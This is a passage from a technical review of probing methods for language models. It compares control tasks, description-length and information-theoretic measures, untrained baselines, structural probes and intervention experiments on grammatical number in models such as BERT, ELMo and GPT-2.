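| Odd grammatical form chosen | 9.4% | 20.2% | 3.6% |
| Odd meaning chosen | 77.5% | 41.1% | 88.7% |

The first method scored better with the classifiers, but the second scored better on the indicator. The indicator gives good evidence that the second method did less damage to meaning. It gives weaker evidence that the first method left more grammar behind, because that method moved both percentages towards 25%, the rate at which guessing would choose each word, and general damage to the vectors would have the same effect. The second method also scored better on another measure, based on how the four words ranked, in all three languages tested.

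Indicator tasks need no training data, but they still need annotation. Building the sets of four required a database of word forms. The gender test needed only a few pairs of explicitly gendered words, and the model's own vectors were used to label 20,000 others. This reduces the annotation needed, but it works only for properties that a few example words can define.

Clustering groups vectors by similarity, without labels. Labels are still needed to find out what the groups mean, and *Probing Classifiers* describes a method that classifies words by the cluster they fall into. A researcher could also inspect unlabelled groups for a property that nobody has defined, then label a few examples from each group instead of thousands of words. However, the strongest similarities between vectors may be unrelated to the property of interest. For example, nouns could easily group by topic instead of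 by number.

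## Whether the information is in the model or learned by the classifier

Even with good labels, a high score needs interpreting. Suppose a classifier learns to predict parts of speech from a model's vectors and gets 97% of new cases right. The usual inference from such a result is:

1. The classifier predicts the label accurately on new text.
2. It could not have done so without help from the representation.
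3. The model therefore encodes the property.

The second premise is the weak one, because "help" can mean two things. The vector for "dogs" may encode that the word is a plural noun, or it may only identify the word, leaving the classifier to learn from its training examples that "dogs" is a plural noun. The score can be the same in both cases, but only the first supports the conclusion.

Researchers can train probing classifiers on many kinds of labels, including labels that the model has no information about, which makes it harder to tell whether the information is in the model or learned by the classifier. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves its whole input, a flexible enough classifier with enough data can learn any task from it.

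### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to measure how well the same classifier learns labels that the model can't possibly encode. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Dogs" might always be an adverb and "bark" always a determiner. A classifier can learn this control task only by memorising the tag of each word. The difference between the two scores is the classifier's selectivity:

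$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on random labels}$$

They also built a control task for finding each word's head. Each word in the vocabulary got one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo:

| Task | Classifier | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
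| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Neural, large hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Neural, small hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Head of each word | Bilinear (one matrix compares two vectors) | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Head of each word | Neural, large hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the large neural classifier beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real labels and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so nearly all of its extra flexibility was used for memorising. Smaller hidden layers, less training data and a penalty on large weights could all raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy on parts of speech. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such classifiers, mostly did not raise selectivity.

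Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. With a linear classifier, ELMo's second layer scored 96.6% on parts of speech, slightly below the first layer and barely above the 96.3% for an untrained network running on ELMo's context-free vectors. But the second layer's selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a classifier there has to rely more on the part-of-speech information the model has encoded.

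*Probing Classifiers* notes that it is less clear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences. Researchers now adapt the idea to whatever shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), classifiers predict whether inserting a vector from a model's written reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so a classifier could do well by detecting position. The control classifiers therefore train on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. The paper scores classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The real classifiers beat the controls by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so they detect more than position.

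*Excess Separability* (2026) tests whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training by comparing vectors for two sets of questions. Random labels are not enough of a control, because the two sets may also differ in style or topic. The paper therefore adds a second control, the best classifier found using surface differences alone.

### Counting the bits

Accuracy ignores how hard the classifier had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort as the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block without any classifier. Both then train the same classifier on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With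 $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at items $t_1,\dots,t_S$, the total length is

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\bigl(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\bigr)$$

where $x$ stands for the vectors, $y$ for the labels and $\theta_i$ for the classifier after block $i$.

Suppose Alice has to send the label "singular" or "plural" for each of eight different nouns. The first two labels take 1 bit each. After training on them, the classifier gives each of the next two correct labels a probability of 0.7, so they take 0.51 bits each. After training on all four, it gives each of the last four correct labels a probability of 0.9, so they take 0.15 bits each. The total is about 3.6 bits. If the labels were random, nothing the classifier learned would apply to new nouns, and Alice could expect to need at least 8 bits.

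Voita and Titov also used a code that sends the classifier's weights along with the labels. Its length is the number of bits needed to describe the weights plus the number needed to describe the labels given those weights, so a more complicated classifier shortens the code only if it saves more bits on the labels than its weights add. This code and the block-by-block code gave similar results. The table shows results for the block-by-block code on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data, with a neural classifier. Sending the labels without a classifier would take over 5,000 kilobits.

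| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Length, real labels | Length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the context-free vectors, accuracy was higher for the random labels than for the real ones, but the random labels took far more bits to encode. The code lengths were also stable across ten classifier designs, with the real labels always getting the shorter code, while accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of the ten.

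Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the context-free vectors were random. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7% with the random layers, but description length grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The context-free vectors alone needed 462 kilobits. ELMo's first layer therefore saved 270 kilobits, and random layers saved 168 of those just by mixing in information from nearby words. Description length shows the effect of training much better than accuracy does, but researchers still need an untrained model for comparison.

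### The case for the strongest classifier

All of this assumes that a classifier which learns too much is a problem. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue the opposite. If the aim is to find out how much information the vectors $R$ contain about the labels $T$, the natural measure is mutual information:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

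$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about a label, in bits, before seeing the vector, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a classifier's average loss on new data gives an upper limit on it, and a better classifier gives a closer limit. On this view, even a flexible classifier can't add information to the vectors, though a weak one can miss some of what is there. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy, and recommend the most accurate classifier available.

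To put the result in context, they subtract the information that remains after a control function $c$ has removed something from the vector:

$$G=I(T;R)-I(T;c(R))=H(T\mid c(R))-H(T\mid R)$$

The main control function in "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" replaces BERT's vector for a word with its vector from fastText, a set of context-free word vectors. The uncertainty about an English word's part of speech is 3.61 bits without either vector, 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and 0.23 bits given the BERT vector. BERT's gain over fastText is therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. For labelling the link between a word and its head, the English gain is 0.55 bits, or 12.2%, the largest percentage among the 11 languages tested.

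The part-of-speech gain was positive in only five languages. In Turkish it was −0.13 bits, although in theory the gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vector for a word also identifies the word. The negative value comes from error in the estimates, so even the strongest classifiers trained were not close enough to ideal to measure differences this small.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. Real words are often ambiguous, as "love" is between noun and verb, but in a control task each word has one fixed label. The best solution is a look-up table that assigns the most common label to unknown words. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common label is correct for 15% of them, the table's accuracy is 1 − 0.05 × 0.85 = 95.75%. A classifier that memorises the labels well gets a lower selectivity score, although learning a language also involves a lot of memorising.

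Pimentel and colleagues accept that, under their theory, BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, because BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors. The same reasoning would apply to most untrained networks. Using a perfect classifier, we would therefore learn something about the language but nothing about BERT. This seems to me a good reason not to use mutual information alone to decide what a model has learned. Researchers want to know what information a model has made easy to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work define ease of extraction. Voita and Titov's code length is one way to define it.

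Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the dichotomy by splitting the classifier's loss into three parts:

$$\text{loss}=H(T)-I(T;R)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$$

The last term measures how far the classifier's predictions $q$ are from the best possible predictions $p$ given the vector. Suppose $H(T)$ is 3.6 bits and the loss is 0.5 bits. We can't tell from the loss alone whether the vectors contain 3.5 bits of information about $T$ and the classifier fails to use 0.4 of them, or the vectors contain 3.2 bits and the classifier fails to use 0.1.

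They then showed that selectivity and information gain are nearly the same measure. If researchers calculate both from loss instead of accuracy, each equals $I(T;R)$ apart from constants and a difference between two KL terms. If the randomisation is perfect and the classifiers are equally good, the two measures differ only by constants.

The experiments support the equivalence of selectivity and gain less strongly than the theory does. Across more than 10,000 classifier settings, the rank correlation between the two was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because measuring the same criterion by accuracy and by loss gave correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. But with correlations this low, a researcher who chose a classifier by one criterion could easily pick one that does poorly on the other. The proof also requires a control function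 that removes all information about the label. FastText vectors keep most of that information, so the result does not cover Pimentel and colleagues' main experiment. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) appropriately describes the equivalence as holding under idealised randomisation.

### Trained and untrained models on words that can't be memorised

The most direct check on the second premise is to test an untrained copy of the model. If a classifier does as well on the untrained copy's vectors as on the trained model's, the model's training did not supply the information that helps the classifier. Early comparisons were discouraging because the two scores were often close. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, attribute this to the test data. In 17 datasets for 10 tasks, mostly in Tenney and colleagues' edge-probing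 format, they counted the test items that a classifier could get right by memory because the same words appear in the training data with only one label. These made up 89.73% of the test items in the part-of-speech data from the English Web Treebank and over 97% in two other part-of-speech datasets.

They removed these items from the test data and compared BERT with a copy whose weights were all random. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on the remaining items for some of the datasets.

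| Task and dataset | Solvable by memory | BERT | Untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (English Web Treebank) | 89.73% | 79.74% | 25.93% |
| Entity type (OntoNotes) | 70.53% | 87.95% | 35.83% |
| Type of dependency link (English Web Treebank) | 37.98% | 69.35% | 32.60% |
| Semantic role (OntoNotes) | 32.07% | 67.79% | 44.45% |
| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 3.35% | 55.10% | 22.39% |
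| Whether two words are linked (English Web Treebank) | 42.44% | 66.54% | 62.66% |
| Hard pronouns | 28.98% | 48.37% | 49.70% |

In 11 of the 17 datasets, removing the items lowered the untrained models' scores more than the trained models', and in eight of those the difference was large. The exceptions include hard pronouns, where both scores are about what guessing would give, and deciding whether two words are linked, which is the task closest to what a structural probe does. On that task, BERT's lead was 4 points with a linear classifier and 7 with a neural one.

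Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that simple classifiers can separate trained from untrained models without using information theory. The part-of-speech result supports this, but memory does not fully explain the earlier close scores. The drops they report imply that BERT scored about 94% before filtering and the untrained copy about 63%. The gap was therefore already 31 points, and filtering widened it to 54.

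The results also depend on the type of baseline. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained context-free vectors in their untrained model, as did Voita and Titov, while Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised everything. When a test word is new to the classifier, a random vector gives it almost no useful information, whereas a trained context-free vector would resemble those of similar words. The 54-point gap is therefore strong evidence that training put useful information into the vectors, but some of this information may be about words in isolation.

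They also question description length. For a simple classifier with $p$ weights and $n$ examples, the cost of the classifier is approximately

$$\frac{p}{2}\log_2 n$$

Describing the weights of a linear classifier with 769 weights and 100,000 training examples takes about 6,400 bits whether the vectors come from a trained or an untrained model, so this number can't help to distinguish the two. The objection is fair for linear classifiers and large datasets, but less convincing against Voita and Titov's experiments, which used neural classifiers and measured how quickly they learned.

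Recent work treats comparison with an untrained model as standard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing against many randomly initialised copies, because a single one may score unusually high or low by chance. It trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's vectors for their names, and did the same for 100 random copies. The probes did only slightly better on the trained model in the earlier layers, but the difference reached about 25 standard deviations in the last ones.

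*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) separates two claims. A property is "decodable" if a linear classifier can extract it, and "emergent" if pre-training put it into the model's layers. The paper measures the second by

$$\frac{F1_{\text{frozen}}-F1_{\text{random}}}{F1_{\text{full}}-F1_{\text{random}}}$$

where "full" is the score after further training of the whole model on the task. If the frozen model scored 70, the random one 40 and the fully trained one 80, the result would be 30/40 = 0.75. Reporting only the score of 70 would hide the fact that a random network gets more than halfway there.

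### Neighbouring words as an alternative explanation

A classifier may score much higher on a trained model than on an untrained one, but the difference doesn't show what the model learned in training. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, propose that training may only give the model a good record of the neighbouring words. A classifier could then label "bark" a noun because the vector for "bark" encodes that the previous word was "loud", even if the model has no representation of nouns.

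They tested whether a word's vector records its neighbours by training classifiers to identify those neighbours from the vector alone, out of a vocabulary of 8,282 words. From BERT's third layer, the classifier identified the next word correctly 62.3% of the time. The best results were 51.2% for the previous word, 24.2% for words two positions away and 14.7% for words three away. With the context-free vectors, accuracy was between about 6% and 12%.

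Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that no existing baseline rules out their explanation. Random labels and context-free vectors don't test for it, because neither involves information about neighbouring words. An untrained network does mix in that information, but a trained one may just record it better. Restricting the classifier doesn't help either, because nobody has proved how weak a classifier must be to be unable to learn a given task itself.

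Their experiments also count against the idea that restrictions reveal what is easy to read. With up to 1,024 training examples, classifiers predicted dependency labels better from context-free vectors than from BERT's middle layers. If the middle layers made these labels easily accessible, their lead over the context-free vectors should have been largest when training data was scarce. The researchers suggest that a classifier first learns easy cases, such as the link between "the" and its noun, and that "the" is easiest to recognise before context changes its vector. With ELMo, joining each context-free vector to a copy of itself put it ahead of layer 1 on small samples, although the copy adds no information. Description length is shorter when a classifier learns from fewer examples, so effects like this could distort it, especially on small datasets.

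This is a strong argument against inferring linguistic structure directly from a classifier's score. However, Kunz and Kuhlmann showed only that information about neighbouring words is available to classifiers, not that classifiers rely on it. Neighbouring words probably don't fully explain the scores, because in Tenney and colleagues' tests ELMo's vectors still worked well for dependencies between distant words, where a narrow window of context-free vectors did not. But the vectors could still contain some other useful summary of the sentence that doesn't correspond to a dependency relation.

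### The model as its own probe

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) removes the external classifier. GPT-2 receives the sentence, a separator, the word in question and an end marker. The researchers added a new symbol to the vocabulary for each label, with a fixed random vector, and the prediction is the label whose symbol gets the highest probability as the next token. Written instructions worked badly with GPT-2, so they instead trained a prefix of up to 200 artificial tokens that comes before the sentence, while keeping the model's own weights fixed.

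| Method | GPT-2, parts of speech | Random GPT-2, parts of speech | GPT-2, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 13.14% | 74.48% |
| Neural classifier | 94.01% | 47.89% | 69.58% |
| Linear classifier | 89.56% | 38.84% | 48.75% |

Always guessing the most common tag would score 12.58%, so prompting learned almost nothing from the random model. Prompting is the best of the three methods by this measure but the worst by selectivity, because it learned the random labels best.

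Running the control task on the random model resolved the conflict. Accuracy under prompting fell to 7.66%, so learning random labels depends on the representations as well as the probe, contrary to the assumption behind control tasks. A trained model's representations make words easy to identify, which helps a classifier memorise anything about them.

This weakens selectivity as a measure, but doesn't show that prompting only extracts information already in the model. The prefix has trained parameters, and it steers a network that is itself a powerful learner. The 74.48% score shows that together they can learn arbitrary labels. Prompting's failure on the random model may only mean that a prefix can't control a network full of noise, an explanation the paper also considers.

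The method also affected which layers seemed to hold the information. The researchers removed most of GPT-2's attention heads, the units that carry out self-attention, and looked at which layers contained the heads each task needed. With a neural classifier, parts of speech came earliest and coreference last, as in Tenney and colleagues' work on BERT, but with prompting, parts of speech came last.

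### Choosing a family of classifiers

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) try to derive the right kind of classifier from a principle. Two models can produce identical outputs while using different coordinates for their internal vectors. They proved that, under certain conditions, the last-layer vectors of two such models differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. They argue that a family of probes should give the same results under any such map and shift. If the family must also have a limited number of adjustable weights, the only possibilities are polynomials up to a fixed degree. Linear classifiers have degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of pairs of numbers, so a degree-2 probe on a vector of 768 numbers has 296,065 coefficients.

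Subject-verb agreement shows why a classifier may need to multiply values. If plural is 1 and singular is −1, the product of the subject's and verb's values is 1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. No weighted sum of the two values separates these cases. On three small Pythia models, a restricted degree-2 classifier raised AUROC from 0.73–0.76 to 0.90–0.96.

However, Lee and Kondor took the subject and the verb of each pair from different sentences, so the model had never processed the two together. The model supplied the grammatical number of each word, and the classifier computed the property in question by comparing them. The principle doesn't prevent this, because it allows any degree. The proof also covers only the last layer, whereas researchers often probe the middle ones.

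Experiments with recent models also don't show that linear or neural classifiers are better overall. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compared the two at predicting, before a model starts to answer, whether it will succeed. The neural classifier was usually little or no better. For one model with extended reasoning, it raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76 but was worse than the linear one at predicting the exact success rate.

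*Reasoning Theater* (2026) used classifiers with their own attention mechanism, which combine vectors from many tokens, to predict the final answers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Linear classifiers on single tokens reached only 32% on multiple-choice questions. As a control, the researchers trained the attention classifier on random labels, and it predicted the model's answers no better than chance. This result can't support their interpretation that the classifier reads out information rather than computing the answer itself, because no classifier trained on random labels could be expected to predict real answers to new questions. Hewitt and Liang's control is informative because each word keeps its random label in the test data, so a classifier can succeed by memorising the labels.

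### Does the structural probe's narrow form protect it?

A structural probe's output has to behave like distances, so the probe can't learn arbitrary labels, which seems to make the second premise more likely to hold. In Lee and Kondor's terms, squared distance is a restricted polynomial of degree 2. Squared distance also keeps its form when the coordinates change, because a shift cancels out in the subtraction and the trained map can compensate for a linear change.

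A probe with a simple form can still memorise. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear classifier compares two vectors through a single matrix, as a structural probe does, yet it got 82.4% on random attachment rules. Requiring a probe to fit distances limits memorising more. A structural probe could not reproduce most of those rules, since they don't produce trees, and Limisiewicz and Mareček's probes fitted random trees badly even on the training data. But those probes' good score on the WordNet hierarchy may come partly from learning distances word by word, so the structural probe's form doesn't rule out memorising.

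For syntax, the low score on ELMo's context-free vectors is good evidence against that kind of memorising, but it doesn't rule out the probe using other information in the vectors. Scores fell on the Jabberwocky sentences, so the form of the probe doesn't prevent it from using meaning. Nor does it guarantee that the probe recovers the tree as accurately as possible, since a parser with the same number of weights found more of the correct links in most languages.

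A structural probe's narrow form makes a good result more specific, because a close fit to tree distances is evidence that the word vectors have a particular layout, however the researcher found the map. But the layout may not come from training. Hewitt and Manning's recurrent layer with random weights was not far behind ELMo at predicting distances, so a structural probe needs an untrained baseline as much as a classifier does.

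## What the three probes show about the same property

A model encodes a property if a researcher can read the property from its representations, and uses the property if its predictions depend on it. Comparing a model with an untrained copy can show that training led the model to encode a property, but not that the model uses it. Subject-verb agreement is a good case for studying this difference because each of the three probes can test some part of agreement.

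### Three results for "Dogs near Rex bark"

To prefer "bark" to "barks" for the right reason, a model needs the information that "Dogs" is plural and that "Dogs" is the subject. A probing classifier tests the first and a structural probe most of the second, while a behavioural probe tests the resulting choice of verb. It is easy to imagine models that would pass two of these tests and fail the third:

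| Hypothetical model | Classifier finds "plural" | Structural probe finds the link | "bark" beats "barks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodes number and the tree, but makes the verb agree with the nearest noun | yes | yes | no |
| Encodes number but no tree, and makes the verb agree with the first noun | yes | no | yes |
| Encodes the tree but not number, and always prefers "bark" | no | yes | yes |

The last two models would fail better behavioural tests. The third would fail on "The dog near Rex", and the second on "Near the dogs, Rex", where the first noun is not the subject. If a model passes many such variations, its predictions depend on the subject's number, so its vectors must carry that number in some form, though perhaps not one that a linear classifier can find. Even then, the model may not follow a general rule. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) points out that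 language models struggle with some complex sentences but not uniformly, which may mean they rely on narrower patterns.

A model's failure on the behavioural test implies little about its results on the other two. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) trained a network to restore missing suffixes in Basque, a language with rich agreement. Classifiers could recover much of the information needed for the correct suffix even when the network predicted the wrong one.

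The structural probe also has a timing problem with decoders, because a decoder chooses between "bark" and "barks" before it computes a vector for the verb. The probe can only find the link between "Dogs" and "bark" in a vector computed after that choice, when the verb's form is already a clue to its subject. With an encoder, a researcher can avoid this by masking the verb and using the vector at the masked position.

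Existing results also suggest that the tests measure different things. Agarwal and colleagues found a mismatch between structural probe scores and minimal-pair accuracy, even within single grammatical phenomena. Structural probes make more errors when an attractor has the same grammatical number as the subject, whereas models choose the wrong verb more often when the attractor's number is different.

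### Changing a vector to change the verb

A more direct way to test whether a model uses the information it encodes is to alter the vectors and see whether its prediction changes. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) did this with the LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had tested on ordinary and nonsense sentences. They first trained classifiers to predict the number of the main verb from the network's state at each word. In the upper of the network's two layers, a classifier was right about 90% of the time on sentences where the LSTM later chose the correct verb, and 62% of the time where it chose the wrong one. This gap was already present at the subject, before any attractor.

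They then ran the test sentences again, paused after the subject, and moved the network's state slightly towards the correct answer. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ that gives "plural" a probability of $p$, the change is

$$\Delta h=\eta\,(z-p)\,w$$

where $z$ is 1 if the correct label is "plural" and 0 if it is "singular". This is the formula for training a classifier with $w$ and $h$ exchanged, because the researcher now keeps the classifier fixed and adjusts the vector. Take the earlier example of a classifier with weights (−1, 2) and constant −1, and suppose the vector for "Dogs" is (1, 0.5). The score is −1, so $p$ is only 0.27. With $\eta$ = 0.5, the value they used, the vector moves to about (0.63, 1.23), and $p$ rises to 0.70.

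After this change, the LSTM processed the rest of each sentence as usual. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", it had originally given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". The change reversed this, almost entirely by making "suggest" less probable.

There were only 41 ordinary sentences, so the first increase is three more correct answers. The second is 18 more out of 369, which is better evidence. The experiment shows that the classifiers had found directions that affect the verb several words later, because a random change of the same size could easily lower accuracy but would be unlikely to raise it. It doesn't offer a practical way to improve the model, since the researchers supplied the correct label each time.

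### Removing a property from a vector

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, took the opposite approach of deleting a property and measuring what the model could no longer do. Their method starts from a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ and removes from each vector the part that lies along $\theta$:

$$h'=h-\frac{\theta\cdot h}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

In the example with two-number vectors, the classifier depends only on how far a vector extends in the direction (−1, 2). Projection moves every point along that direction until it reaches the line through the origin in the direction (2, 1), which is at right angles to (−1, 2).

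| Word | Vector | Classifier's score | Vector after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (0.5, 2) | 2.5 (plural) | (1.2, 0.6) |
| dog | (1.5, 0) | −2.5 (singular) | (1.2, 0.6) |
| cats | (−0.2, 1.4) | 2 (plural) | (0.4, 0.2) |
| cat | (0.7, −0.4) | −2.5 (singular) | (0.4, 0.2) |

For "dogs", $\theta\cdot h$ is −0.5 + 4 = 3.5 and $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is 5, so the projection subtracts 0.7 × (−1, 2). Afterwards "dogs" and "dog" have the same coordinates, and the classifier gives every word a score of −1. The difference between "dogs" and "cats" remains because it lies along the line.

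The example is unusually simple. In a vector of 768 values, a second classifier can often predict grammatical number from another direction after the first has been removed. In iterative nullspace projection, the researcher trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until no classifier does better than guessing the most common label. Each round removes at least one dimension, along with any other information encoded there. If most plural nouns in the training data were animals, for instance, the projection might also remove some information about animals.

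A researcher can also reverse grammatical number instead of deleting it. Rocchetti and Ferrara, in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, describe moving the vector for "cat" to the plural side in "The cat that chased the dog is sleeping", with "is" masked. If the model then prefers "are", it was using the number of "cat". This is more convincing than a drop in accuracy, because we wouldn't expect general damage to a vector to favour one particular wrong answer.

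### What BERT loses

Elazar and colleagues removed six properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. The words were not masked in the main comparison, so BERT only had to reproduce a word already in its input. It did this 94% of the time before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Classifier's accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
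|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A classifier could find the start of a phrase more accurately than the type of a dependency link, yet removing information about phrase starts did no harm. Across the six properties, the classifier's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing the property (rank correlation of about 0.09). Six properties are too few to rule out a relation, but the two rows on phrases show that a model can encode a property without using it at that layer.

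When Elazar and colleagues masked the words and removed information about phrase boundaries from earlier layers, they found that the middle layers mattered for prediction. BERT may therefore use this information early and then retain it without using it again. The layer where a property is easiest to read can also differ from the layer where it most affects prediction. With masked words, removing information about the broad part of speech harmed prediction most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although classifiers could read it accurately only towards the last layers.

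Removing information about the broad part of speech hurt BERT's predictions of some masked words much more than others. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one case BERT replaced "and" with "rotate".

The result for dependency links is the least secure, because removing up to 738 of 768 dimensions leaves very little of any vector. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of three properties. They then tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per label. That direction is the difference between the average vector for the label and the average for all the others. In the dogs and cats example, it is the same direction the classifier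 found.

| Property removed | Original method | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With the more precise method, all three properties pass the control, so the conclusion that BERT uses them stands. But removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points rather than more than 80, so most of the original loss came from destroying other information. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, gave even smaller losses.

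As a second check, the researchers added the correct label to each damaged vector and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to about 97% for all three properties after mean projection, but reached only 87% for dependency links after the original method.

### Where BERT uses number

General word prediction is an imprecise measure of whether a model uses one property, since many properties affect it. Lasri and colleagues chose a task that the model already does well and can solve only by using the property in question. For grammatical number, they used the agreement sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected from Wikipedia. They masked the verb, removed number from BERT's vectors at a single layer in each test, and checked whether BERT still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

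Classifiers could tell almost perfectly at every layer whether nouns and visible verbs were singular or plural. At the masked verb, they could not detect number at first, but it became detectable over roughly the first seven layers. Removing number from the subject's vector lowered agreement accuracy only up to layer 8, and removing it from the masked verb's vector did so only after layer 9. By then, the subject's number has evidently reached the verb's position, and BERT no longer uses the subject's own vector for agreement, although a classifier can still read number from that vector in the last layers.

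Nouns and verbs also turned out to have separate codes for number. Removing the directions that a classifier had found in verbs did no harm at the subject, and removing those found in nouns did no harm at the masked verb. A single classifier trained on nouns and verbs together was almost perfectly accurate, but removing its directions had little effect at the masked verb. From its accuracy alone, one might have concluded that BERT has one general code for number and uses it throughout.

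Lasri and colleagues blocked self-attention between chosen positions to find out how information about grammatical number reaches a masked verb. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when the verb could not take information directly from the subject, but by up to 40 when every other word was also prevented from doing so. Most of the information therefore passes through other words on the way. A structural probe that links "Dogs" to "bark" finds a relation between their vectors, but that link may not be the path the information takes.

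### Properties a model does not need

Removal experiments depend on finding the right directions. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, avoided this problem by making a property useless during training. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. They did the same with singular subjects and singular objects, then trained classifiers on the resulting sentence vectors. The table gives the results for a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

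| Property | Property varied in training | Property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Classifiers were almost equally accurate in both cases, so their accuracy did not show whether the property was useful for the task. They can't have achieved this by memorising words, because the target words in the test data did not occur in their training data.

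Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on large amounts of text. When the models started with random vectors instead, the score for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This result does not transfer directly to language models, because they are trained to predict words, and tense and number often help with that. But even with random initial vectors, the classifiers stayed above chance, and in artificial data, models encoded properties that occurred purely as noise. These results suggest that some information persists just because nothing in training removes it.

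### Interventions on decoders

Researchers have since applied these interventions to decoders, often using different methods to find the direction to change. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a vector using a few active "features" out of thousands. They looked for features that link a plural subject to a plural verb in Pythia-70M, a small open model. Removing these features from the vectors of plural subjects, as in "the men in the park", made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to those of singular subjects made it produce plural ones.

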